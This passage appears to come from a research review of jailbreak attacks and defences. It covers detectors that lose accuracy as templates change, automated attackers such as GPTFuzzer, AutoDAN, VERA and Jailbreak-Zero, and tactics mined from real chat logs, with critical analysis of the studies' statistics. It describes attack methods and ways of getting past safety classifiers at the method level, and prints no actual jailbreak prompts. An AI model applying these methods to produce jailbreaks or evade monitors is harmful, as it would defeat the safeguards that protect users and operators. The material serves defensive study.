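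Self-training worked about as well as human labelling. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of benign requests, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the self-trained detector and one retrained on correct labels both caught 99.7%.

Self-training can keep up with new templates only if each one resembles earlier ones closely enough for the current detector to recognize it. The detector then learns the new template's features, which helps it recognize the next variation. Piet and colleagues found that the unchanged detector's confidence fell slowly over the months, which suggests that most new templates were still fairly familiar when they appeared. But if the detector misses a jailbreak, the prompt enters the training data labeled as harmless, and the next detector may be more likely to miss similar jailbreaks.

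The method was less reliable with a poorer start or a weaker detector. The next table gives the share of jailbreaks caught when 1% of benign requests caused false alarms.

| Labelled data at the start | Retraining | Never retrained | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
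| One week | Every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| One month, with most of the model frozen | Weekly | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In the last four rows, the self-trained detector did slightly worse than one that was never retrained. But those experiments ran only once, and the unchanged detector's results were uncertain by about two percentage points in the main experiment, so self-training may not have done any real harm. It clearly did worse than retraining on correct labels. Retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, to save money, also removed the benefit, lowering the share caught from 99.8% to 97.8%.

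### A monitor for unfamiliar attacks

Because self-training depends on gradual change, Piet and colleagues built a second system, called active monitoring. It looks for the effect that all universal jailbreaks share, which is getting a model to answer many different harmful requests.

The monitor first checks whether the target's reply was harmful, and ignores the prompt if it was not. A language model then separates the exploit from the payload. The monitor combines the exploit with ten other requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor flags the original prompt as a jailbreak.

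Counting kinds of harm helps exclude prompts written for a single purpose. If a long story is designed to get one particular answer, the model may ignore the new request and give that answer every time. All ten replies might then be harmful, but they would contain only one kind of harm.

On the main dataset, the monitor was less accurate than the self-trained detector. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts and 95.9% of those that produced a harmful reply. But it did much better than the self-trained detector on two automated attacks absent from the dataset, GCG and AutoDAN. GCG uses a model's gradients to find a string of text that makes the model comply. Among prompts that produced harmful replies, the monitor caught 79% of the GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN attacks, compared with 14% and 10% for the self-trained detector.

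The detector that kept up with ten months of forum templates therefore missed at least 86% of these attacks.

Other detectors have the same weakness. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, on 100 unsafe requests in four forms. LlamaGuard caught 72% of the plain requests, 50% of those in a role-play template, 20% of those embedded in code and 12% of those in a simple encoding. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten such classifiers. Qwen3Guard did best on public prompts, with 91.0% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on 145 newly written prompts.

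Young's comparison is weaker evidence. Many of the new prompts hid their intent behind a plausible business or research purpose, while the public ones were often openly harmful, so the new prompts may have been harder to detect whether or not the classifiers had seen anything like them. Young also found that the ten classifiers together missed 45.9% of the forum jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, so old templates can get past a detector years later.

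One response is to adapt faster. *Rapid Response* (2024) found that training a safety classifier on a few examples of each new jailbreak, together with automatically generated variants, greatly reduced the success of further attacks. Yang and colleagues built a classifier that flags prompts unlike its training data and updates itself on them. Both methods require a person or a system to notice the new attack first.

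Detecting new attack methods is still difficult. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) looks for them in a stream of attack prompts, using the target model's internal representations. One system compares the last ten prompts with each known method and raises an alarm after three consecutive comparisons without a match. It detected 45.8% of unfamiliar sources. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%, but old attacks affect its results for longer after the stream changes. With either system added, an existing defence caught 7 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that would have succeeded.

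### How slow the change really was

The finding that templates changed slowly depends partly on how Piet and colleagues built their dataset. Most of the change comes from simulated users moving between 74 templates as votes shifted. Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so, later changes in the simulated part of the data reflect only the changing popularity of existing templates, and new jailbreaks could enter the dataset only through the forum prompts. This would make templates appear to change more slowly than they did.

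*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) provides some independent support for gradual change. In a sample from more than two million real conversations, the complexity of users' messages stayed about the same over time. But the study's only test for a jailbreak was the toxicity of the messages, so an insult could count as an attempt while a politely worded jailbreak did not. Its complexity measures, such as vocabulary and readability, could also stay the same even if strategies changed completely.

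Forum users were still finding new attacks in 2025. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 of them between January and May and tested them on nine commercial models. Psychological manipulation worked better than technical tricks, and attacks that worked on one model often failed on others. But in 2023, the best templates written for ChatGPT had also worked on several other companies' models. A detector trained on one set of widely shared templates may therefore be less useful now, although the two studies used different models and prompts.

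The benign requests in JailbreaksOverTime may also have made detection easier. Piet and colleagues took them from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and left out the harmless forum prompts because most involved role play or world-building. Shen and colleagues had found that jailbreaks were especially close in meaning to harmless role-play prompts. A service with many role-playing users might therefore see more false alarms. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns more generally that a threshold that gives few false alarms on one kind of harmless traffic may give many more on another.

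Finally, Piet and colleagues studied only universal, single-turn jailbreaks written by people, and assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. But some of the people behind these prompts were already trying to avoid detection. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking one another not to post "Anarchy" prompts on public platforms, and those prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

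## Searches that start from templates and searches that do not

An automated search that starts from templates like the forum jailbreaks can save a lot of time, but its results are harder to interpret because some of its success may come from the people who wrote the templates rather than the search.

### GPTFuzzer's pool of templates

Fuzzing is a way to find faults in software by running it on large numbers of random or altered inputs. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, applied the idea to language models. They collected jailbreak templates from the internet, choosing ones that accept any question and fit in a single message. These templates are the seeds, and they make up the initial pool. GPTFuzzer then repeats four steps:

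1. It picks a template from the pool.
2. A language model turns the template into a new one with the same or a similar meaning.
3. The program inserts a harmful question and sends the prompt to the target.
4. A judge model checks the answer. If the attack worked, the new template joins the pool. Otherwise, the program discards it.

This is a good way to revive old jailbreaks. Yu and colleagues describe a template that worked on one version of ChatGPT but failed on the next until they added text at the beginning. But the changes tend to keep the original idea. Step 2 could easily turn the play prompt from the detective novel example into the film prompt, but it would be unlikely to produce the editor prompt unless one of the seeds already claimed some kind of authority.

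The loop also favours seeds that succeed early. Suppose the pool starts with 70 templates, and one of them produces 30 working variants before the others produce any. That family now makes up 31 of 100 templates, so even a random pick comes from it 31% of the time, up from 1.4% at the start.

A cleverer way of picking can make this worse. One rule that Yu and colleagues tried, called UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), picks the template with the highest score:

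$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n+1}}.$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the template's average reward so far, $N$ is the number of rounds, $n$ is the number of times the rule has picked this template, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours templates that have done well, and the second favours those the rule has rarely picked. After 100 rounds with $c = 0.5$, a template with an average reward of 0.6 over 50 picks would score 0.81, while one that had failed on all five of its picks would score 0.62, so the rule would pick the successful template again. With $c = 1$, the scores would be 1.02 and 1.24, and the rule would pick the template that had failed.

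Yu and colleagues warn that UCB can fix on one "seed lineage" and make the pool less diverse, so they designed a tree search to spread the picks more widely. The tree search makes better use of the seeds, but it does not add strategies missing from all of them.

Fuzzing can also work without templates. *Effective and Evasive Fuzz Testing-Driven Jailbreaking Attacks against LLMs* (2024) describes a fuzzer that starts with an empty pool and has a language model use three mutation strategies to build prompts around each question. But people designed those strategies, so their ideas may still limit what the search can find.

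### AutoDAN's rewrites of a single prompt

AutoDAN has an even narrower start. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, begin with one handcrafted jailbreak, the prototype, and have a language model rewrite it many times. The rewrites form the first population of a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the best candidates. The score of a jailbreak text $J$ for a question $Q$ is

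$$S(J) = \log P(r_1, \dots, r_k \mid J, Q),$$

where $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the words of an opening that agrees to the request. A higher score means that the target is more likely to start its answer by agreeing.

The best prompts go through to the next round unchanged. To fill the remaining places, the program selects prompts, favouring those with high scores, and swaps sentences between them. The language model then rewords some of the results. The program also gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, then replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with the highest-scoring words.

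None of these steps is likely to introduce a new strategy. All the parents descend from one prompt, so swapping their sentences mostly recombines different wordings of the same text. Liu and colleagues intended this because the prototype had already worked. They considered it "imperative not to deviate too far from it" and varied mainly the words and the sentence structure.

AutoDAN needs the target's output probabilities, so it is not strictly a black-box attack. Liang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *KDA*, note that it cannot attack commercial models. They also compared its variety with that of GPTFuzzer and PAIR, which has no templates but does have three sets of instructions. They used a topic model to label each prompt and divided the number of distinct topics by the number of prompts:

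| Target | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.4% | 36.2% | 23.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 22.9% | 44.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | not possible | 35.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4 | not possible | 36.6% | 39.8% |

AutoDAN was the least varied on both models it could attack, as its design would suggest. The comparison between the other two is less clear, since PAIR was much more varied on two targets, about equally varied on GPT-4 and much less varied on Llama 2. The labels also reflect topics rather than strategies. The methods hardly differed in vocabulary variety, with distinct words making up between 61% and 66% of the text for every attacker on every target.

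Liang and colleagues then trained a single model to imitate all three attackers and mixtures of their styles. Its topic ratio was between 53% and 61% on the four targets. This was clearly higher than the ratio for any of the three attackers on Llama 2 and GPT-4, and about level with PAIR's on the other two targets. Combining several narrow attackers can produce a broader one, although it still learns from what they found.

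### Fixed, dynamic and embedded templates

*Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (Kim, Na and Choi, 2025) divides templates into two kinds. In a fixed template, only the inserted request changes, so the method is easy to reproduce but the resulting prompts are very similar. In a dynamic template, a language model or another automatic method writes new text around each request, which makes the prompts more varied but can leave the original request vague or missing. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,500 dynamic prompts from a public dataset, and it placed few in the most sensitive categories of harm.

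As a compromise, they use an embedded template, in which GPT-4o rewrites an existing template so that the request affects several parts of the text but the overall structure stays the same. In the detective novel example, a fixed play template would always use the same two librarians and insert the question about the murderer in the slot. An embedded version might make the librarians friends of the victim who argue about the murderer throughout the scene.

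Kim and colleagues combined 20 fixed templates and 20 embedded templates with 22 harmful requests. They measured how widely the embeddings of each template's 22 prompts were spread. The average variance in direction was 0.00096 for fixed templates and 0.00548 for embedded ones, almost six times as high. A measure based on straight-line distance gave nearly the same ratio.

The low figure for fixed templates is almost inevitable, since most of the text in the 22 prompts is identical. The embedded prompts spread out because the request affects more of the text, but this spread largely reflects different goals. GPT-4o had instructions to preserve each template's structure, and nothing in the experiment suggests that its rewrites used more strategies. The two sets also came from different source templates, which could explain some of the gap.

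The wider spread came with only modest success. On a scale from 1 (full refusal) to 4 (full compliance), the embedded prompts averaged 2.40 and the dynamic prompts 2.29, although the dynamic prompts got more fully compliant answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on existing templates and that they tested it only with GPT-4o.

### What VERA rewards

In *VERA*, Lochab, Yan and colleagues (2025) object to searches that start from seed templates because these templates rely on publicly known weaknesses, which are the easiest for developers to fix. They instead train a small language model to write jailbreaks for one harmful request at a time, without seed templates.

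They treat the task as a problem of probability. Let $x$ be a prompt and $y^*$ a harmful answer to the request. An ideal attacker would draw prompts from the distribution of prompts that lead to such an answer. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(x \mid y^*) \propto P(y^* \mid x)\,P(x).$$

The attacker model defines its own distribution over prompts, $q(x)$. Training adjusts $q$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\log P(y^* \mid x) + \log P(x) - \log q(x)\big].$$

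The first term rewards prompts likely to get a harmful answer. An outsider cannot calculate that probability, so VERA replaces it with $J(x)$, a judge's score between 0 and 1 for the target's answer.

The second term rewards plausible prompts. The prior, $P(x)$, is the probability that the attacker model would have written the prompt before training. This term makes the model less likely to produce gibberish that the judge scores highly.

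The third term penalises the attacker for putting too much probability on any one prompt. Averaged over all prompts, $-\log q(x)$ is the entropy of the attacker's output, which is higher when the attacker spreads its probability over more prompts.

With the judge's score in place, the whole objective equals

$$\log Z - D_{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*), \qquad q^*(x) = \frac{P(x)\,J(x)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $P(x)J(x)$ over all prompts. The divergence $D_{KL}$ is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible attacker therefore sends each prompt in proportion to its prior probability times its judge score. The next table works this out with made-up numbers for three of the stand-in prompts.

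| Prompt | Prior | Judge score | Product | Share of ideal attacker's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 36% |
| Film | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 36% |
| Editor | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 27% |

An attacker rewarded only by the judge would do best by sending the editor prompt every time, while the ideal VERA attacker keeps using all three prompts.

But VERA can neglect a strategy that works very well if the untrained model would rarely produce it. If the untrained model would write a prompt in cipher once in a million tries, and ciphers always work while other prompts work a tenth of the time, even the ideal attacker would send a cipher only about once in 100,000 tries.

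Entropy also rewards different wordings as much as different strategies. A thousand equally likely paraphrases of the play prompt have an entropy of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, while ten equally likely strategies with one wording each have only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$.

VERA uses no seed templates, but its designers still guide the attacker model towards the usual approaches. Their instructions suggest ten kinds of strategy, including role play, historical context and claims of expertise, though the attacker can go beyond this list.

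Lochab and colleagues found that the pull towards the prior also helped the attacker succeed. When they compared different settings, the success rate was 76.5% with no pull, 94.0% with a weight of 0.8, and 87.5% with a weight of 1.2.

### Taking away the templates that already worked

Lochab and colleagues compared VERA with GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN on 50 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, with Vicuna 7B as the target. Each method produced 100 attacks per behaviour. They calculated self-BLEU separately for each behaviour so that differences between goals would not count as diversity. VERA's attacks were substantially less alike than those of the two seeded methods, GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN.

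They also found that GPTFuzzer's and AutoDAN's attacks were much closer to their initial templates than VERA's were to its initial instruction. This comparison is less fair because a template is itself a jailbreak prompt, while VERA's instruction tells another model how to write one. The wording of VERA's attacks would probably differ from the instruction's anyway.

Many of the templates that GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN start from could jailbreak Vicuna without any changes. With these templates, both methods did slightly better than VERA over 100 attacks, but when Lochab and colleagues removed them, both did worse. A good part of the two methods' success therefore came from the starting templates rather than the search.

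This test may even understate the seeds' contribution, because the pool still held templates that fail by themselves. Such a template may need only a small edit to work, like the one that Yu and colleagues revived on ChatGPT.

However, Yu and colleagues report success rates above 90% on ChatGPT and Llama 2 even when GPTFuzzer started only from templates that had failed. The two results are compatible, since a search can eventually find a jailbreak for most questions and still produce fewer successes per hundred attempts. The studies also used different targets, budgets and judges. Together, the results suggest that GPTFuzzer can turn failed templates into working ones but benefits a lot from starting with some that already work.

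Lochab and colleagues also compared the methods by limiting each to 1,250 seconds instead of 100 attacks. VERA then found more than five times as many successful attacks as either version of GPTFuzzer, and 2.5 times as many as either version of AutoDAN. After training, VERA can write many prompts in parallel, but it sends more of them to the target. Much of this advantage could disappear on a commercial service that limits calls or charges for each one.

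There are several reasons to be cautious about VERA's results. Vicuna 7B was a weak target even when it was new in 2023. In the paper's main HarmBench results, it answered 24.3% of harmful requests without any jailbreak, compared with 0.8% for Llama 2 7B. VERA succeeded on 70.0% of requests with Vicuna but 10.8% with Llama 2. The paper reports no error bars. On another set of 50 questions, with success judged by keywords, GPTFuzzer beat VERA on Vicuna by 100% to 86%.

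Self-BLEU also measures only wording, and Lochab and colleagues did not count strategies, so VERA's prompts may be many new phrasings of a few familiar strategies.

The attacker that VERA trained also differs from the ideal one. Training stops as soon as any prompt passes the judge's threshold, because further optimisation tended to make the attacker's output degenerate. VERA generates 32 prompts at a time and checks them before updating the attacker. If the untrained attacker succeeds on 5% of its prompts, there is an 81% chance that training will stop before the first update. Every update therefore uses a batch in which no prompt succeeded.

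For easy requests, then, VERA's variety may be mostly what a language model can produce from a good instruction without further training. Training did matter for harder requests. When Lochab and colleagues froze the attacker and let it write just as many prompts, it succeeded on 48.5% of requests, compared with 94.0% after training.

The evidence is mixed on whether prompts that stay close to public templates are easier to filter out. VERA's prompts got past LlamaGuard 17.5% of the time, and AutoDAN's 6.25%. Lochab and colleagues suggest that the classifier had seen templates like AutoDAN's in training. But against SmoothLLM, a defence that tests randomly altered copies of a prompt, AutoDAN succeeded 95% of the time and VERA 58.75%. The researchers attribute this to AutoDAN's handcrafted text being robust to such changes.

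### Starting from a policy

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, goes further and removes the list of strategies too. It gives the attacker only a description of the harm, which can be a single behaviour, as in HarmBench, or a policy that covers a whole category. A policy against spoilers, for example, would cover the ending of every novel, so the attacker could choose the book as well as the strategy.

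In the basic version, an attacker model, usually Gemma 3 27B, writes thousands of prompts in parallel and does not refine them. The researchers send each prompt to a smaller open model five times and have a judge check the answers. In the tests with policies, a prompt counts as successful only if all five answers are harmful. For a closed target, they first find the prompts that work best on open models, then send it those.

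This method succeeded on 99.5% of 200 HarmBench behaviours against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. It had 30 tries at each behaviour, chosen from 1,000 candidates. Two people reviewed the answers and confirmed at least one harmful answer for each of the 199 behaviours that the judge had counted as broken on the closed models.

A large budget does not fully explain these results. Hu and colleagues gave PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which refine their prompts step by step, the same attacker model as Jailbreak-Zero and the same number of calls to it. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Jailbreak-Zero succeeded 92.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 28.0% for PAIR.

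The choice of attacker model mattered much more than the instructions it was given. Jailbreak-Zero still jailbroke Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 96.5% of the behaviours when it used PAIR's instructions instead of its own. The rate fell to 30.5% when the attacker was Vicuna 13B instead of Gemma. A capable attacker model can apparently write jailbreaks with little human guidance.

Results were more uneven on newer models. The method succeeded on 70.5% of behaviours with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 64.0% with a preview of Gemini 3 Pro and 14.0% with GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting. At a medium setting, GPT-5's service rejected most of the prompts outright. Hu and colleagues suspect a separate safeguard was responsible.

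### Coverage, diversity and fidelity

Success on a fixed list of behaviours does not show how much of a policy an attacker has explored, so Hu and colleagues define three further measures. They use the 14 policies behind LlamaGuard, such as those on privacy, defamation and elections. For $P$ policies in one language,

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \mathbf{1}(x_p > N),$$

where $x_p$ is the number of distinct successful prompts for policy $p$ within a fixed budget. With 10,000 attempts and $N = 1{,}000$, a policy counts as covered if more than 10% of attempts produce a distinct success. Two prompts are distinct if they share less than a third of their two-word sequences.

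$$\text{Diversity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} n_p,$$

where $n_p$ is the number of topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts. A program groups the prompts by their embeddings, then counts each group and each prompt that fits no group as a topic.

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \frac{\text{PPL}_D}{\text{PPL}_p}.$$

PPL is perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. $\text{PPL}_D$ is the perplexity of a model trained on real user prompts, measured on those prompts, and $\text{PPL}_p$ is the same model's perplexity on the attacks. A higher fidelity score therefore means that the attacks look more like what users write.

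The next table shows the results with Llama 3.1 8B as the target.

| Attacker | Policies covered (of 14) | Average success | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 9 | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| Basic, guided towards ordinary user text | 8 | 12.6% | 175.9 | 0.498 |
| Basic, asked for new topics | 8 | 16.3% | 225.3 | 0.474 |
| Trained on successes | 13 | 56.2% | 181.9 | 0.433 |
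| Trained on successes without near-duplicates | 12 | 52.5% | 346.4 | 0.436 |
| Trained on successes and user-like text | 12 | 50.9% | 169.2 | 0.553 |
| Trained without near-duplicates and on user-like text | 12 | 48.4% | 321.0 | 0.506 |

The measures conflict because the attacker has a fixed number of attempts. It can raise its success rate by repeating a strategy and a topic that work well, but then it finds fewer topics. Trying new topics uses some of those attempts on ideas that are less likely to work. When Hu and colleagues showed the basic attacker an earlier success and asked for a different topic, the success rate fell from 21.1% to 16.3%.

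Fidelity conflicts with success for another reason. Some of the phrases that get past a model's safety training are ones that few users would write. Hu and colleagues raised fidelity by mixing the attacker's word probabilities with those of a model trained on user prompts:

$$(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\pi_D.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the attacks looked slightly more like real prompts, but the success rate fell to 12.6%. Most people are not trying to jailbreak a model, so imitating their prompts more closely probably weakens the attacks.

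Training the attacker on pairs of successful and unsuccessful prompts to prefer the successful ones more than doubled its success rate but reduced diversity and fidelity. Removing near-duplicates from the successful examples almost doubled diversity, from 181.9 to 346.4, and lowered success by only 3.7 percentage points. Some of the loss of diversity therefore came from repetition in the training data, which is fairly easy to fix.

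The last attacker in the table beats the basic version on all four measures. Hu and colleagues call it Pareto-optimal, which strictly means that no available attacker is better on one measure without being worse on another. Their experiments support only the weaker claim that training can improve every measure at once. The basic version also had fewer successes for some policies, which left fewer prompts in which to find topics and may explain part of its lower diversity score.

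Too much training on the same policies also made the attacker less successful on others. Hu and colleagues trained it on the nine policies that the basic version already covered and tested it on the other five. Success on those five rose at first but began to fall once the training set exceeded 3,000 examples per policy. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to strategies that suited the training policies.

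The judge was less reliable in these tests than on HarmBench. Human reviewers checked 140 prompts that it had counted as successful, and for 22 of them they judged none of the five answers harmful.

The diversity score counts topics, so an attacker could score highly by using a single strategy on many topics. Hu and colleagues had another model describe the strategies behind some of the successful prompts, and its descriptions included a fictional pretext and a request disguised as historical analysis. Both appear in the list that Lochab and colleagues gave to VERA. Gemma received no such list, but its training data probably included text about jailbreaks, so an attacker without templates may still rely on ideas that people published years earlier.

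## Tactics mined from real conversations

Chatbot logs include jailbreaks that people tried privately and never posted on forums. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (June 2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues searched two public collections of logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for what they call tactics, the devices that users rely on to get past a model's refusals. They used the results to build an attacker, WildTeaming, and a safety-training dataset, WildJailbreak.

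### From two chat logs to 5,688 clusters

The researchers started with single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the answer. They sent the prompts to Tulu 2 7B, a model with only light safety training, and kept the 16,854 whose answers LlamaGuard classified as harmful. This step was meant to remove undisguised prompts, which they assumed even a lightly trained model would refuse.

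They then read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand, such as adding irrelevant details or dictating the first words of the answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 first identified the plain request behind the disguise. It then compared the two versions and listed every tactic it found, quoting the words that revealed each one. It had to name and define any tactic that wasn't on their list. In the detective novel example, GPT-4 might reduce the play prompt to "Who is the murderer?" and list the fictional scene as a tactic.

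GPT-4 found 105,438 tactics, about six per prompt, but many had nearly the same definition. The researchers grouped the definitions into 5,688 clusters by embedding similarity, with a threshold of 0.75. Some clusters contained tactics they had not seen documented before, such as opening with a content warning or hiding the harm in a joke.

For comparison, they applied the same procedure to 666 of the forum templates collected by Shen and colleagues and to prompts from three automated attackers:

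- PAIR keeps rewriting its prompt in response to the target's replies.
- TAP does the same along several branches and drops the less promising ones.
- PAP has a language model reword the request using techniques of human persuasion.

They also included ordinary safety-training data such as HH-RLHF, which is mostly plain requests. The last column of the table is the number of clusters divided by the number of prompts, a calculation that is not in the paper.

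| Source | Prompts | Tactics per prompt | Clusters | Clusters per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 5.49 | 2,526 | 0.32 |
| WildChat | 8,981 | 6.93 | 3,903 | 0.43 |
| Both logs | 16,854 | 6.26 | 5,688 | 0.34 |
| Forum templates | 666 | 6.57 | 510 | 0.77 |
| PAIR | 400 | 4.64 | 162 | 0.41 |
| TAP | 398 | 4.68 | 149 | 0.37 |
| PAP | 398 | 3.93 | 118 | 0.30 |
| HH-RLHF | 500 | 1.77 | 66 | 0.13 |

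### Comparing samples of different sizes

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the logs contain the richest set of tactics, and the logs do have the most clusters in total. But the researchers took 25 times as many prompts from the logs as from the forums, and 42 times as many as from PAIR. Per prompt, the forum templates have more than twice as many clusters as the logs.

The figures per prompt are also misleading because they favour small samples. The first few hundred prompts introduce many new tactics, while later ones mostly repeat them. Rarefaction, which Song and colleagues used on their attackers, would correct this by averaging the number of clusters across random samples of, say, 666 prompts from the logs.

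The published totals give a lower limit on how many clusters a smaller WildChat sample would contain, though an exact count would require a list of the clusters in each prompt. New clusters appear fastest at the start, so a random 5% of the prompts should contain, on average, at least 5% of the clusters. A sample of 400 WildChat prompts should therefore average at least 174 clusters, and probably many more. That exceeds the totals for PAIR, TAP and PAP, so WildChat's lead over the automated attackers does not come from sample size alone.

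The same calculation leaves the other comparisons unsettled. For 400 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the lower limit is 128 clusters, which is below PAIR's total. For 666 prompts from WildChat, it is 289, which is below the forum templates' 510, so the templates could be more or less varied than a WildChat sample of the same size.

The logs also cover many more goals than a standard set of test requests, and some clusters depend on the goal. For example, one of the larger clusters involves giving the model a sexual character. Even an inventive attacker would have little reason to use that tactic when working through a list of requests about other subjects.

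### What counts as a tactic

GPT-4 found 1.77 tactics per prompt in HH-RLHF, even though most requests in that dataset are undisguised. This is partly because the hand-made list of tactics includes asking politely and making an unusual request, and partly because the instructions told GPT-4 to be exhaustive. The largest cluster in the logs, with 5.9% of all tactics, is "specific detailed instructions", which would describe many ordinary prompts. So some of the 5,688 clusters are probably not ways of getting past a refusal.

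The clustering also made mistakes, splitting one tactic across clusters and grouping different tactics together. Coded language appears in at least two of the 20 largest clusters, one for symbols and one for explicit content. A cluster about playing a rule-breaking character also includes threats to the model's existence.

The level of detail has an even larger effect. One list in the paper gives 15 broad tactics, led by fictitious scenarios at 15.5%, and their shares add up to 77%. Another gives the 20 largest clusters, whose shares add up to only 26%. Users seem to rely heavily on a few general ideas but carry them out in thousands of specific ways. In the Italian red-teaming exercise, Giarrusso and colleagues similarly placed 51% of the attacking conversations in one of their seven families, the one covering impersonation and fiction.

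Later researchers have grouped the tactics differently. In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) extracted 912 strategies from WildJailbreak, although Jiang and colleagues had built its disguised prompts from only the 500 most common clusters of tactics. Hossain's team probably counted separately some variants that the original clustering had merged.

The 397 strategies that Song and colleagues used come from Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. According to Papernotes' summary, they extracted about 17,000 skills from 32 papers on attacks and compressed them into about 400. This list, too, includes plain requests, which describe what the attacker wants rather than a way of getting it. One entry covers asking where to obtain illicit goods, and another covers asking openly for help with wrongdoing.

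Shen and colleagues grouped 1,405 forum jailbreak templates as whole prompts and found 131 communities. Jiang and colleagues used fewer than half as many templates, but split each one into about six tactics and grouped the tactics into 510 clusters.

### How many clusters the logs missed

The two logs have 2,526 and 3,903 clusters separately and 5,688 combined, so about 741 must appear in both, assuming all three totals use the same clusters. Jiang and colleagues do not estimate how many clusters remain undiscovered, but the overlap allows a rough estimate by capture-recapture, a method for counting wild animals.

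Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later, 20 of another 100 fish have marks. Marked fish then make up about a fifth of the lake's population, so there are about 500 in all. In general, if the two catches contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ animals and $m$ appear in both, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

For the chat logs, this gives

$$N = \frac{2{,}526 \times 3{,}903}{741} \approx 13{,}300.$$

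By this estimate, the two logs together contain about 43% of all clusters. But the method, which biologists use to count animals, assumes that every animal is equally easy to catch, that the first catch does not affect the second, and that the biologist always recognizes a marked animal. None of these assumptions fits the logs well.

Common tactics are much more likely to appear in a log than rare ones, which makes the estimate too low. If there were 1,000 tactics, and 100 of them appeared in every log while each of the others had a 10% chance of appearing, each log would contain about 190 tactics, and about 109 would appear in both logs. The formula would give a total of about 331 instead of 1,000. Users who copy the same published jailbreak into different chatbots also increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

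Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. If GPT-4 describes the same tactic differently in each log and the clustering does not group the descriptions together, the tactic counts as two. Suppose each of two logs contains a random half of 1,000 tactics. They would share about 250, and the formula would correctly estimate a total of 1,000. If the clustering missed half of those matches, the estimate would be 2,000.

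Other methods use the number of rare finds. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) describes a famous case in which the naturalist Corbet had trapped 118 butterfly species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and 24 four times. Good and Toulmin later showed that the number of new species to expect from the same amount of trapping again is

$$118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + \dots = 75.$$

If many species have been seen only once, there are probably many others not yet seen. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies estimates based on this idea to fuzzing, treating a program's behaviours as species. Similar estimates for jailbreak tactics would not require comparing two logs, but they would be even more sensitive to bad clustering, because every odd wording by GPT-4 would look like a rare tactic.

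The estimate of 13,300 could therefore be far off in either direction. It is safer to conclude that the count was still growing quickly. WildChat added 3,162 new clusters to those found in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and LMSYS-Chat-1M added 1,785 to those found in WildChat. More logs would almost certainly have produced many more clusters, though it is unclear how many would have been new ideas.

### Finding a second attack

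The WildTeaming attacker gives a language model a harmful request and a few randomly chosen tactics, and the model writes a prompt that uses them. Two filters then discard prompts that have drifted from the request or lost its harmful intent. The attacker does not need the target's replies to improve its prompts, so it can write many in parallel and reuse them on other models.

Jiang and colleagues argue that the usual success rate hides a lack of variety, since an attacker needs only one working prompt per request to score 100%. They therefore measured how often an attacker could find several different ones. Let $\text{ASR@}i$ be the share of requests for which it finds at least $i$ distinct successful prompts in 30 tries. Two prompts are distinct if their embedding similarity is below 0.75. The score is the average for one to five prompts:

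$$\text{Distinct-attacks score} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \text{ASR@}i.$$

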